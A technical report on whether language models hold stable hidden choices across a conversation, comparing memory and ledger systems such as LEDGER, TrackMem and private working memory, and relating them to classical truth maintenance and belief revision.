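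They ran the same test on a task closer to real use, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a medical trainee asks about symptoms. Each figure in the table is the share of 50 games the model passed.

| What the model could read | Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | Hangman, Qwen3 235B | Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 12% | 12% | 26% | 14% |
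| Conversation and the best of four existing memory systems | 14% | 8% | 50% | 28% |
| Conversation and all its earlier hidden reasoning | 82% | 98% | 54% | 82% |
| Private memory that the model updates when it decides to | 72% | 78% | 50% | 26% |
| Private memory that the software updates every turn | 98% | 100% | 96% | 56% |

When GPT-OSS 120B had access only to the conversation, it mostly failed Hangman by answering yes to several different words. In the diagnosis task, it tended to reject every illness, including the one it named in another copy of the same conversation. Forking the Hangman game after two, six or eight turns instead of four made little difference to its results.

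The four existing systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS) save material from the conversation and retrieve what looks relevant. During one game of Hangman, Mem0 had stored that the user wanted to guess the letter "h" and that the game allowed six lives, but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that such systems do no better than a model without memory. This holds for Hangman, but in the diagnosis task Mem0 raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26 to 50 percent. It is not clear why, though part of both scores may be due to the model often choosing sarcoidosis.

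The private working memory that Baldelli and colleagues propose is a short block of text, hidden from the user, that the software adds to the model's context at every turn. It has sections for goals, facts and current notes. In one game it recorded that the secret word was "planet", along with the letters guessed so far. In the better-performing version, a separate call to the model rewrites the block after every reply, and this call can read the hidden reasoning for that turn before the software discards it. The block usually stayed under 100 tokens, while keeping all the hidden reasoning took about ten times as much space.

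The last two rows of the table are the most useful comparison for a ledger. The memory is the same in both, but the model does worse when it has to decide for itself whether to write something down. A ledger that relies on the model to report its unstated choices without being prompted will probably miss many of them.

A model that has a secret in its memory can still reveal it to the user. With the automatically updated memory, Qwen3 32B passed 92 percent of Hangman games but only 18 percent of diagnosis games, where it often named the illness during the conversation.

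### External and implicit inconsistency

A model's unstated choice can change without leaving any trace in its answers. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* calls it external inconsistency when two of a model's answers $a_i$ and $a_j$ cannot both be true. Implicit inconsistency occurs when the model's pick changes but every answer so far fits the old pick and the new one. If $e_t$ is the original pick, $e'$ the new one, $b_k$ the model's distribution over the candidates at turn $k$, and $f(q,e)$ the correct answer to question $q$ about candidate $e$, then

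$$\arg\max_{e} b_k(e) = e' \neq e_t \quad\text{while}\quad f(q_i, e_t) = f(q_i, e') \text{ for every question } q_i \text{ so far}.$$

For example, a model that switches from 34 to 84 after confirming that its number is even has not contradicted itself.

To detect such switches, the researchers gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99 and told it to choose one secretly. Another model tried to find the number by asking yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the first model which number it had chosen. They then continued the main conversation without that question or its reply. The drift rate is the number of times the reported choice changed, divided by the number of turns.

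GPT-4o's drift rate was 43 percent, and its pick changed at least once in every game, but a second model that checked its answers found no contradictions. DeepSeek V3.1 had a similar drift rate, 38 percent, but visibly contradicted itself in 81 percent of games. Both models always gave their most likely output, so the growing text caused the changes, not chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drifted most, changing its pick at every turn without a visible contradiction. All three models are now old.

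A benchmark that scores only visible answers would rate GPT-4o's play as perfect. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) scored a game of Twenty Questions this way, counting a game as lost only if the model contradicted an earlier answer. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 95.5 percent and the cheaper Flash-lite 82.5 percent. These scores measure how consistent a model's answers are with one another, but not whether the model had a word in mind.

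### Training against each kind separately

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* also reports an attempt to train the fault away in Qwen-2.5-14B, using 1,009 number-guessing dialogues without visible contradictions. The training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P^{t}_{\text{probe}} \,\|\, P_{\text{initial}}\right) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} \right].$$

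The cross-entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ rewards the model for reproducing the side-branch answers in the training data. The KL term measures how far the model's distribution over the ten numbers at turn $t$ has moved from its distribution at the first probe, and is zero only if the two are identical. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero tests one term alone.

| Training | Drift rate | Games with a visible contradiction |
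|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy only | 32% | 14% |
| KL only | 14% | 100% |
| Both | 14% | 95% |

Training with cross-entropy removed most of the visible contradictions but barely changed the drift. Training with the KL term made the model's pick much more stable, but the model still gave contradictory answers in every game. Combining the two gave almost the same result as the KL term alone.

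The experiment is small. The percentages of games are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 games per condition, and many games shared their opening turns. One measure also points the other way, since the average shift in the model's distribution from one turn to the next fell from 3.30 to 0.47 with cross-entropy but only to 1.41 with the KL term. It is also unclear why practice at reporting a pick should make the yes-or-no answers more consistent. Still, the gap between 14 and 100 percent is too large to dismiss, and it means that a fall in visible contradictions is poor evidence that a model's unstated choices have become stable.

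### Seventeen models and the number seven

It is also possible to look for a hidden choice without asking the model what it chose. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used 17 models, the newest from April 2025. Each conversation asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and then asked whether it was one particular number. They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers. If a model really picks a number $x$ before the question and answers honestly, it says yes to $i$ exactly when $x = i$, so

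$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(x = i) = 1.$$

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, because they answered no to almost every number from 1 to 10. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess was to be right, and any one guess out of ten is probably wrong. The yes answers were mostly for seven, the number people also tend to pick.

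A few models had sums close to 1, including Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.09. This doesn't prove that they had picked a number, because a sum near 1 can be a coincidence. When the range was 1 to 3, the same GPT-4o's sum rose to 2.18, which means it often said yes to more than one of the three numbers. When the range was 1 to 20, the sum fell to 0.08. Sums this far from 1 rule out that the model had picked a number and was answering honestly.

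In another of their experiments, GPT-4o secretly chose one of 60 objects and answered up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight and other properties with those of other objects. In 13.5 percent of games, it answered all 250 without contradicting itself. When the researchers named the object at every question and also supplied the correct rankings, that share rose to 27.5 percent. GPT-4o contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of games even with all the necessary facts, so a model can misapply a choice that a ledger supplies.

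Models that reason at length did much better on a number trick, but they could have done so without having any numbers in mind at the start. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, then gives instructions for shuffling and discarding them. The last remaining number always equals one set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1 got this right in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 97 percent, while GPT-4o managed at most 3 percent without step-by-step reasoning. Because the trick works for any four numbers, a reasoning model can pick them when it gets the final question and then work through every instruction in writing.

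### What a side-branch probe measures

Shkolnikov objects to the description of the side-branch experiment's results. Asking which number the model selected adds text to the context, and the model computes its answer from the new text as well as the old. The probe therefore shows what the model favors after reading the question rather than a belief stored beforehand, so a series of different answers doesn't show that a stored belief has changed.

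The experiment with ten options supports this objection. When Gemma and Qwen were told only to choose secretly, their answers drifted across repeated probes, much as they did in the side-branch experiment. When the prompt included the choice, the drift almost disappeared. The simplest explanation is that the drifting models had never made a choice.

The objection does not apply to every claim about hidden states. Other researchers look for beliefs in a model's internal activity instead of its answers, and Shkolnikov accepts that this can provide evidence that a representation existed before the question was asked. But even a perfect reading of that activity would show no difference between two runs in which the model had processed exactly the same text.

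For a ledger, it matters less whether drift comes from a changed belief or from having no belief, because in either case the model's answers may differ when a user asks for its choice at turn 3 and again at turn 8. In this report, implicit inconsistency therefore means a change in the answer the model would give, without assuming anything about what it believes.

### Systems that keep their hidden reasoning

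The theorem applies to agents that see only the public conversation, which until recently included most reasoning models. In June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* still said that a model's hidden reasoning was discarded between the steps of a conversation. OpenAI has since changed the default for GPT-5.6 models, which now receive the available reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-6.1 Sol supports the same setting, but models released before GPT-5.6 do not receive earlier reasoning by default. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude can also build on its earlier reasoning if the application sends that reasoning back.

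A model with this access is no longer a public-only agent. If $r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}$ is the hidden reasoning from earlier turns, its reply comes from

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, x_t).$$

If $r_1$ contains the word GALAXY, the distribution can differ between the GALAXY game and the JUNGLE game, and step 3 of the proof fails. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a model that has written its choice down where the user can't see it. In the forked-dialogue test, models that kept all their hidden reasoning passed 82 to 98 percent of Hangman games, which suggests that a hidden record works in practice. The failures of the commercial chatbots in November 2025 may therefore not recur on newer systems with the right settings.

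A reasoning model can keep a choice it has not written in its reply only if it makes the choice in its reasoning and that reasoning reaches the next turn. It may not reason at all about a request as simple as "think of a word". GPT-5.1, for example, showed no reasoning when it agreed to play Hangman. Reasoning can also be lost when a conversation changes models or accounts. OpenAI lets models reuse reasoning only within the same family, so a conversation that moves from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 loses it. Anthropic drops reasoning that the new model or account can't use and gives no error message, but the original model can read it again if the conversation switches back.

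On its newer models, Anthropic ties hidden reasoning to all the text before it, including the instructions and earlier messages. If the software changes any of that text, the request can fail or the model can lose the reasoning. A ledger that keeps its entries in the instructions and revises them between turns could therefore cause either problem. It would be safer to leave the earlier text alone and add each new or corrected entry at the end.

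The ledger also cannot copy the choice out of the hidden reasoning. OpenAI does not return the text of that reasoning, and an application that stores the reasoning itself receives it encrypted. To record an unstated choice, the software has to make the model write it separately, as the private working memory does. Otherwise, a number chosen on Monday is available on Friday only if the application replays Monday's conversation, with its hidden reasoning intact, to a model that can still read that reasoning.

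## How a conversation becomes ledger entries

To turn a sentence in a transcript into a ledger entry, a person or program has to work out which property the sentence describes, what value it gives, who said it and when, and whether it counts as the current answer. In *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes entries and fixed rules determine what happens to them. The system is for coding agents that return to the same project over many sessions.

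### From sentence to claim

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent that the payments service runs on PostgreSQL 14, one version of a widely used database program. LEDGER treats the message as an event with an identifier, a user, a session and a timestamp. Tool results, documents, code changes and the agent's own messages are events too. After the session, a model called the extractor reads the events and lists the claims it finds, each in the form

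$$\langle \text{event},\ \text{slot},\ \text{value} \rangle.$$

A slot is one property of one thing. Here the slot is `payments-service/database` and its value is PostgreSQL 14. A slot can have only one current value, so the software can find conflicts by comparing values, whereas finding a contradiction between two free-form sentences takes interpretation. This works only if the extractor uses the same slot every time the property comes up, so its input includes the user's existing slots and their values, with an instruction to reuse the slots.

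Because the extractor is a language model, it can invent things. Its output format only lets it cite events that exist, and the software drops any claim whose value does not occur in the text of its event. This check catches an invented version number, but it does not catch a claim that misreads "We are not on PostgreSQL 14" as saying the opposite, because the value does occur in that sentence.

### The five write rules

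The software applies the claims one at a time, in the order of their events. How it handles each claim depends partly on the source's trust level.

| Source | Trust level | If the slot is empty | If the slot has a different value |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message, tool result or code change | 3 | Sets the value | Replaces it |
| Document | 2 | Sets the value | Replaces it only if its level is 2 or lower |
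| The model's own message or tool call | 1 | Stays unconfirmed | Becomes a dispute |

Each claim falls under one of five rules:

- Restate applies when the claim repeats the current value. The software adds the event to the entry's provenance and keeps the higher of the two trust levels.
- Supersede applies when the value is different and the source is at least as trusted as the current entry. The software closes the old entry and opens a new one.
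- Dispute applies when the value is different and the source is less trusted. The software keeps the claim for audit but never retrieves it to answer a question.
- Introduce applies when the slot has no current value and the source has level 2 or 3. The software opens an entry.
- Hold applies when the slot has no current value and the source has level 1. The software sets the value aside, unconfirmed, until a source of level 2 or 3 fills the slot. If that source agrees, the software opens an entry dated from its statement. If it disagrees, the held value becomes a dispute.

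Islam and colleagues trace the payments database through twelve days:

| Day | Source | Claim | Rule and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Introduce: the entry is current from day 1 |
| 3 | README, the project's introductory document | Postgres 12 | Dispute: the software keeps it for audit only |
| 5 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Restate: the entry gains a second supporting event |
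| 9 | Log of a database migration | PostgreSQL 16 | Supersede: version 14 ends on day 9 and version 16 begins |
| 12 | User | "forget the database" | The software erases both entries and the dispute, and leaves a marker without a value |

On day 10, the ledger lists PostgreSQL 16 as the current database and still shows that the service ran on PostgreSQL 14 on day 6. On day 13, queries for the current version and the day 6 version both return only a notice that the user requested deletion.

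The trust levels assume that certain sources are reliable, and that assumption will sometimes be wrong. A mistaken tool result can override an old statement by the user, but a new and correct document cannot. Islam and colleagues tried a stricter policy that also held back values first stated in documents. It lost nine correct answers and corrected no wrong ones.

### Valid time and recording time

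An entry can have two kinds of time. Valid time is the period in which the value was true, and recording time is when the memory learned it. If someone asks at time $t$ about the situation at an earlier time $t'$, the right entry satisfies

$$\text{valid from} \le t' < \text{valid to} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{recorded} \le t.$$

Suppose a team migrates its database on Tuesday, the agent names the old database on Wednesday, and the team first mentions the migration on Friday. The ledger lists the new database as valid from Tuesday and recorded on Friday. These two times show that Wednesday's answer was false, but that the agent had no way of knowing it. If the agent gives a different answer after the team mentions the migration on Friday, they also show that the change is justified by new information.

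LEDGER can't make this distinction because it uses one timestamp for both. If a user writes "we migrated last Tuesday", LEDGER gives the migration the message's date, so Wednesday's answer would look correct. In Islam and colleagues' coding test, every change is stated on the day it happens, so the test does not measure the effect of this simplification. ENGRAM, the system in Wang's *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026), keeps the two times separate. It stores each fact with the period in which it was true, the period in which the system accepted it, and a pointer to the fact it replaced.

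### What LEDGER does with the model's own statements

Nothing the model says can set or change a value in LEDGER. This keeps the model's guesses out of the record, but it also means the record does not bind the model to its earlier statements.

In the software library example, the model calls the library safe for concurrent use on Monday and unsafe on Friday. On Monday the slot is empty and the source has level 1, so the ledger software holds the claim as unconfirmed. The slot is still empty on Friday, so the ledger software holds the opposite claim too. Neither claim becomes current, and the rules do not report a conflict between them. LEDGER+EP, a version that adds a search over the raw conversation, does not send the model's messages to the extractor at all.

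The programmer can also promote the model's claim by accident. If the programmer writes on Tuesday, "The library is thread-safe, so let's share one copy", the claim becomes current at level 3 because a user has stated it. Its entry names the user as the source, although the user was only repeating the model. When the model says on Friday that the library is unsafe, the software files the correction as a dispute and never shows it to the model again.

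Code changes can also become ledger entries. The trust level depends on the kind of event, so a code change has level 3 even if the model wrote the code. A design can enter the ledger once the model has built it, but not while it is only a recommendation.

A ledger of commitments needs claims about what the model said, such as "On Monday the model said that the library is safe." The transcript proves that claim, but the model's statement is weak evidence that the library is safe. A system could store the claim about the conversation at the highest trust level while leaving the library's safety unconfirmed. It could then report that the model had contradicted itself without determining whether the library is safe.

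### Designs that record commitments

In *Recall Isn't Enough*, Tang and colleagues write the record before the sentence. The model first proposes a commitment as structured data, such as a recommended option together with the rules and evidence it relies on. Software checks the proposal against the rules that the user has confirmed,

$$h_t = \{(\phi_j, \pi_j)\},$$

where each $\phi_j$ is a test that a proposal passes or fails, and $\pi_j$ records where the rule came from. Among the proposals that break no rule and have the required evidence, the software picks the most useful, and only then does the model put it into prose. If no proposal qualifies, the system asks a question, declines, or asks the user to change the rules. An accepted commitment also updates the system's state, so later answers have to respect the obligations that follow from it.

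With this order, the software does not have to infer afterwards what the model committed itself to. However, the model can still express a valid structured commitment in prose that implies more than the software approved. The model also needs the right evidence to pass the check. When Tang and colleagues applied the same check to a model prompted with the raw history or a long context, at most 9.2 percent of runs produced a recommendation that passed, compared with 49 to 60 percent for their full system.

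Cheung, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *TrackMem*, use the word commitment for a figure that a speaker has decided on and may revise, such as a price target or a limit on the size of an investment. They call a figure that was simply true when stated, such as a market price, an observation. The software files each figure under a key:

$$(\text{speaker},\ \text{entity},\ \text{kind},\ \text{slot},\ \text{period}).$$

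The period is empty for most commitments, so a new price target has the same key as the old one and replaces it. An observation's period is its date, so Monday's and Tuesday's market prices have different keys and both stay. The system keeps earlier values in a history, with the start and end dates of each. It also keeps a separate list of claims, each a single assertion from one turn, and never revises them, so a speaker's current position can change without altering the record of what the speaker said.

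Cheung and colleagues built TrackMem as the memory of an investment assistant, and in that product the speaker is the user. After its launch in July 2026, the system recorded figures from the assistant's replies as the user's commitments. It now stores a figure only if the user states or adopts it. Because the key begins with a speaker, the same structure could also store the model's commitments separately.

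OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents in chat channels, comes closest to recording a model's promises. Its mid-2026 documentation describes a feature called commitments that is off by default. After the agent replies, the software makes a hidden call to a language model to find occasions to follow up later. Most of the documentation's examples concern the user, such as having an interview tomorrow, but in one the agent says it will follow up after something changes. For each follow-up, the software stores the agent, the conversation, the channel, the period in which it is due and a short suggested message. Explicit requests such as "remind me at 3 PM" go to a separate scheduler.

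When a commitment falls due, the software shows it to the model, which can either send one message or dismiss the commitment. The model does not have the original conversation in its context and cannot use its tools. An agent that promised to look at the test results in the morning could therefore send a message about them but could not look at them. The commitment also stays in the channel where it arose, so a promise made in one chat has no effect on what the same agent does in another.

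### Accuracy against the full history

A system can also give the model the whole conversation, called full replay, instead of extracting entries. Islam and colleagues compared the two approaches on synthetic coding histories in which facts changed, documents went out of date and users asked the agent to forget things. On histories they had not looked at while designing the system, LEDGER+EP, which combines the ledger with conversation search, answered 91.1 percent of questions correctly. The ledger alone scored 88.2 percent and full replay 83.3 percent.

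Full replay did worse mainly because it shows the model every old and wrong value next to the current one. On the development histories, where full replay scored 82.1 percent, 65 answers contained a wrong value. In 45 of them, the model used a value from an out-of-date document or its own earlier guess instead of what the user had said. Full replay also got worse as the history grew, falling from 89 to 71 percent over a simulated 540 days, while the ledger alone stayed between 85 and 93 percent.

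This test favors the ledger because Islam and colleagues wrote both the system and the histories, and because contradictions in those histories come only from documents and the model, the two sources with the lowest trust rank in the ledger. The results show that fixed rules follow a trust policy better than the model did, but not that the policy is right. GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, extracted the claims and answered the questions, and a newer model might pick out the current value more reliably.

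LongMemEval, which Islam and colleagues did not design, is a benchmark of 500 questions, each posed after about 48 chat sessions. Several groups have used it to compare stored memory with the full chat history. They used different models, so scores are best compared within a row.

| Test | What the memory stored | Memory | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues, 210 questions | Ledger only | 41.0% | 74.8% |
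| Islam and colleagues, 210 questions | Ledger and raw conversation | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Islam and colleagues, 210 questions | Facts extracted by Mem0 | 71.0% | 74.8% |
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | Facts extracted by Mem0 | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| Wang | Facts, summaries and raw conversation | 83.6% | 73.2% |

LEDGER+EP tied with full replay while showing the model 1 percent as much text, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from 6.2 points worse to 6.2 points better. It tied only in the mode that adds raw conversation to every answer. The mode that searches the conversation only when the ledger has no entry scored 70.5 percent here, compared with 91.1 percent on the coding histories.

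The benchmark's most relevant questions for self-consistency are the 30 about something the assistant had said. On these, the ledger alone scored 3 percent and full replay scored 97 percent. Adding the raw conversation to the ledger raised its score to 97 percent.

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) found a large advantage for the full history. The full history also scored 35 points higher on LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations, but only 7 points higher on PersonaMem v2, whose questions are about stable personal details. This study and the one by Islam and colleagues both tested Mem0, a widely used system that extracts short facts, but Mem0 scored 49 percent in one and 71 percent in the other. The two tests used different extraction models, instructions and questions, so neither score is a fixed property of extracted memory.

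An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, isolated the effect of extraction by changing only what the system stored. Raw passages scored 22.0 points higher than extracted items on LongMemEval and 15.9 points higher on LoCoMo. Storing both caused no detectable loss of accuracy on LoCoMo. Extracted items did better when An planted facts that already had the form the extractor expected. On questions that combined several such facts, the system passed 81 percent of the time with extracted items and about 25 percent with raw passages.

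These results favor keeping the transcript and using the ledger to look up what is current. Wang reports that recall fell during development when only facts were used and recovered when passages were added, though this was not a controlled comparison. In the TrackMem tests, removing the speakers' original wording from the context lowered accuracy by 13.6 points, and removing the recorded figures lowered it by 3.3.

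Even when a model can read the full history, it does not always score higher with it than with TrackMem. On questions about revised figures, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 86.5 percent with TrackMem and 82.0 percent with the whole conversation. But Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which reasoned before answering, scored slightly higher with the whole conversation (78.5 percent) than with TrackMem (76.8 percent) across all four types of difficult question.

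When accuracy is close, cost can decide between extracting memory and resending the full history. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit estimate that with about 100,000 tokens of history, extracted memory becomes cheaper after about ten questions. In Islam and colleagues' figures, it is cheaper from the second question. The results differ partly because Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit applied a 90 percent discount to resent text, while Islam and colleagues charged full price each time.

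When a conversation outgrows the context limit, many systems replace the older part with a summary. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 project rules into a simulated conversation, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3. After three rounds of summarising, 46 percent of the rules remained, and the model kept working without any sign that rules were missing. Separate records avoid this loss because the software can make room for new text without rewriting old entries.

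### Where extraction goes wrong

*MemTrace* (2026) distinguishes extraction errors, in which important information never enters the store, from errors in updating, deleting, retrieving or using it. LEDGER failed 47 of 512 development questions, none of them because the software misapplied a write rule. Twenty failures came from not matching the question to a slot, and sixteen from questions about a time before the first value the extractor found. In four cases the old value stayed current because the extractor missed an update that the event stated indirectly. For example, "build #812 reported by Jenkins" implies that the project now uses the build tool Jenkins.

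Memory systems can easily lose qualifiers. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) gave memory systems a description of a character called Thorne, who starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored memories included his automaton building and his motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model hedged instead of saying no. Using a stronger model inside the memory system did not generally help.

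An gives a shorter example. A user writes "Please use type hints everywhere", asking for notes in the code about what kind of data each variable holds. A summary records this as "the user prefers type hints", which drops "everywhere", the word that made it a rule. On questions about such instructions, a memory made of summaries gave the exact answer 14 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for one that retrieved the original wording. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) reports that extraction dropped the modifier "trans" from one dialogue, and adds that a fixed extraction prompt cannot keep a consistent level of detail across different kinds of conversation.

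Dropping a qualifier from a ledger entry can hide a real contradiction or create a false one. Suppose the model had said on Monday that the library is safe for concurrent use if each thread has its own copy. An entry that says only "safe for concurrent use" would appear to support Tuesday's design, in which all the threads share one copy. It would also appear to conflict with a warning on Friday against sharing a copy, although that warning agrees with Monday's full statement.

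Tentative wording disappears in the same way. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave three memory systems a casual remark that Alice had been promoted to administrator. Mem0 and LangMem, which rewrite conversations as facts, turned it into a flat statement every time. The third system, which stored the original words, never did. Kwon also had five models decide on Alice's requests for access. They granted 81 percent of the requests when a note described her as an administrator without hedging, and between 0 and 40 percent when the note included "probably". For most of the models, adding that the claim came from a user made almost no difference. Recording the source in a separate field is therefore not enough if the entry's wording is more certain than the speaker was. The software has to either act on the source, as LEDGER's rules do, or keep the hedge in the entry.

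Hypothetical statements cause a similar error. In one of the TrackMem test conversations, an investor named Sarah says she now discounts a company's future income at 8.25 percent. She later says she would raise that rate by another quarter point if interest rates went up. A system that takes the latest figure will record 8.5 percent, which she never adopted. The same can happen when a programmer writes "assume the library is thread-safe". In LEDGER this is a user message at level 3, and the words occur in the text, so only the extractor's judgement prevents the assumption from being recorded as a current fact.

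LEDGER's software treats "inventory" and "inventory-service" as two different things. If the extractor files the first database under one name and its replacement under the other, both values stay current and no rule detects a conflict. Merging slots too readily is worse in one respect, because a price target for one account could then overwrite a valid target for another. Cheung and colleagues tell their system to create a new slot when the descriptions do not make clear whether an existing one fits, because a duplicate does less harm than a lost value. This is a drawback in a record meant to catch contradictions, since the software never compares opposed statements in separate slots.

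## Truth maintenance and belief revision in classical AI

LEDGER's write rules replace outdated values but don't withdraw conclusions drawn from them. AI researchers took up this problem in the 1970s. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system recorded the reasons for each belief, so a program could trace which beliefs depended on one it had retracted. Johan de Kleer's 1986 system recorded the assumptions on which each belief ultimately rested. Meanwhile, philosophers and logicians asked what any rational change of belief should preserve, regardless of how a program implements it. Some recent memory systems for agents revive parts of this work.

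### Nodes, reasons and labels

A truth maintenance system and a problem solver together form a reasoning program. The problem solver contains the subject knowledge and passes each inference it draws to the truth maintenance system, which stores it and determines which beliefs currently have support. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that the two components treat the same sentence differently. The problem solver can use the structure of a rule about all libraries of a certain kind to infer that a particular library is safe. The truth maintenance system stores the rule, the fact that the library is of that kind, and the conclusion as three unanalysed symbols with a link between them.

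In Doyle's system, every statement has a node. A node is "in" if the program currently believes the statement and "out" if it doesn't. Being out is different from being false. A program that knew nothing about the library would have both "the library is safe" and "the library is unsafe" out. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, writes a reason as

$$(I, O, c),$$

where $I$ is the in-list, $O$ is the out-list and $c$ is the node that the reason supports. The reason is valid, and $c$ has to be in, when every node in $I$ is in and every node in $O$ is out. If both lists are empty, $c$ is a premise. If the out-list contains a node, $c$ is an assumption, which the program holds only as long as it has no evidence to the contrary.

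The table gives the library example in this form. It adds a few statements to show what happens to beliefs with different kinds of support.

| Node | Statement | Reasons | Tuesday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | The library is unsafe for concurrent use | None until Friday | Out | In |
| S | The library is safe for concurrent use | U is out | In | Out |
| D | All worker threads can share one copy | S is in | In | Out |
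| P | Each thread needs its own copy | S is out | Out | In |
| T | A test with separate copies started in 0.8 seconds | Premise | In | In |
| F | The service can start in under a second | D is in, or separately T is in | In | In |

On Friday a bug report arrives, and the problem solver makes U a premise. The system then withdraws the claim about the library as follows:

1. The new reason for U is valid, so U changes from out to in.
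2. The system follows the recorded links from U to every node whose label depended on it, directly or through other nodes, and clears those labels.
3. It works out the labels again. The only reason for S requires U to be out, so S goes out.
4. D needs S, so D goes out as well. P needs S to be out, so P comes in.
5. F has lost the support of D but still has T, so F stays in.

The system deletes nothing, so if the bug report turns out to concern another library and the problem solver removes the reason for U, S and D come back in without being derived again.

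The result depends on how the problem solver recorded Monday's answer. In the ledger at the start of this report, that answer had no recorded reason, so Doyle's system would have labelled it "out" from the beginning. In the table, it is an assumption, which contrary evidence can overturn. If the problem solver had made it a premise instead, S and U would both be "in" on Friday, along with the design that relies on S.

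A labelling can satisfy every recorded reason and still be wrong. Suppose the programmer adds a second reason for S on Wednesday, arguing that the library must be safe because the threads share one copy of it. S and D now support each other. After Friday's bug report, both nodes could stay in with valid reasons, although nothing outside the loop supports either. Doyle's system therefore requires well-founded support, which means that every node that is in needs a chain of valid reasons that never relies on the node itself. S and D have no such chain, so both go out.

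Out-lists can also leave the system with several acceptable labellings, or none. Doyle describes an example about Richard Nixon, who as a Quaker was presumably a pacifist and as a Republican presumably was not. If each conclusion holds unless the other is in, either one can be in, but not both. If a node's only reason has the node itself on its out-list, no labelling works, because the node has to be in whenever it is out. When several labellings are acceptable, Doyle's program is designed to change as few beliefs as possible, but it only approximates the smallest change because the exact one is hard to compute quickly.

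### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

The bug report bore directly on the claim about the library, but often a program detects only that some of its beliefs can't all be true. Suppose that on Thursday, before the bug report, a test of the shared design corrupts its data. That would not happen if the library were safe and the test machine worked. The problem solver therefore creates a contradiction node and gives it a reason whose in-list contains S, the corrupted data C, and the assumption K that the test machine works. All three are in, so the contradiction node comes in too.

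Doyle's program responds with dependency-directed backtracking:

1. It follows the reasons back from the contradiction node to the assumptions beneath it, S and K. It leaves C alone because C is a premise.
2. It picks one of the assumptions as the culprit, say S.
3. It adds a reason for a node on the culprit's out-list. U receives a reason with K and C on its in-list.
4. U comes in, S goes out, and the contradiction node loses its support.

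The new reason records why the program gave up S. If a technician later finds that the test machine is faulty, K goes out, U loses its reason, and S comes back in. But logic alone did not require giving up S rather than K. Doyle's program narrows the choice to assumptions that do not depend on other assumptions, and S and K both qualify.

Backtracking never removes a premise. If a contradiction rests entirely on premises and on reasons without out-lists, the program keeps the contradiction node as a belief. If a ledger stored every statement by the model as a premise, backtracking could therefore not retract any of them.

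The same records save a program from repeating work. De Kleer gives an example with three variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each of which is 0 or 1. The program must compute the same slow function for each variable, and the results for $x$ and $y$ must differ, as must those for $y$ and $z$. Checking all eight combinations takes 24 computations. A search that always undoes its latest choice first takes 14, but once $x=0$ and $y=0$ have failed together, changing $z$ can't help. A program that records which choices caused each failure, and keeps the results it has already computed, needs only six computations, one for each value of each variable.

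The recorded set $\{x=0, y=0\}$ is a nogood, a set of assumptions that cannot all hold. The program avoids every later combination that contains it.

### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's system works with one labelling at a time. De Kleer found this frustrating when he wrote programs to diagnose faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, predicts the measurements, and looks for assumptions that lead to contradictory predictions. It has to compare those predictions, so it has to keep them all available, but Doyle's system makes it abandon one before it can examine another.

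De Kleer's system gives each node a list of the sets of assumptions from which it follows, in place of a single mark of in or out. He calls such a set an environment and the list a label. If $J$ is the collection of recorded justifications, a node $n$ holds in environment $E$ when

$$E, J \vdash n,$$

meaning that $n$ follows from the assumptions in $E$ together with the justifications. The label omits any environment that contains a nogood, and any that contains a smaller environment already on the list. To find out whether $n$ holds under some consistent set of assumptions, the program only has to check whether that set contains one of the environments in the label.

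Suppose the conclusion "the service fits on the small server" follows from A and B together, and separately from C:

- A: The installed library is safe for concurrent use, so the threads can share one copy.
- B: The installed version is 3.0, and one copy of it needs little memory.
- C: The server is getting a memory upgrade that leaves room for separate copies.

The label of the conclusion is $\{\{A,B\},\{C\}\}$. The release notes then reveal that version 3.0 is not safe for concurrent use. A and B can't both be true, so the system records $\{A,B\}$ as a nogood and removes it from every label:

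$$\{\{A,B\},\{C\}\} \;\longrightarrow\; \{\{C\}\}$$

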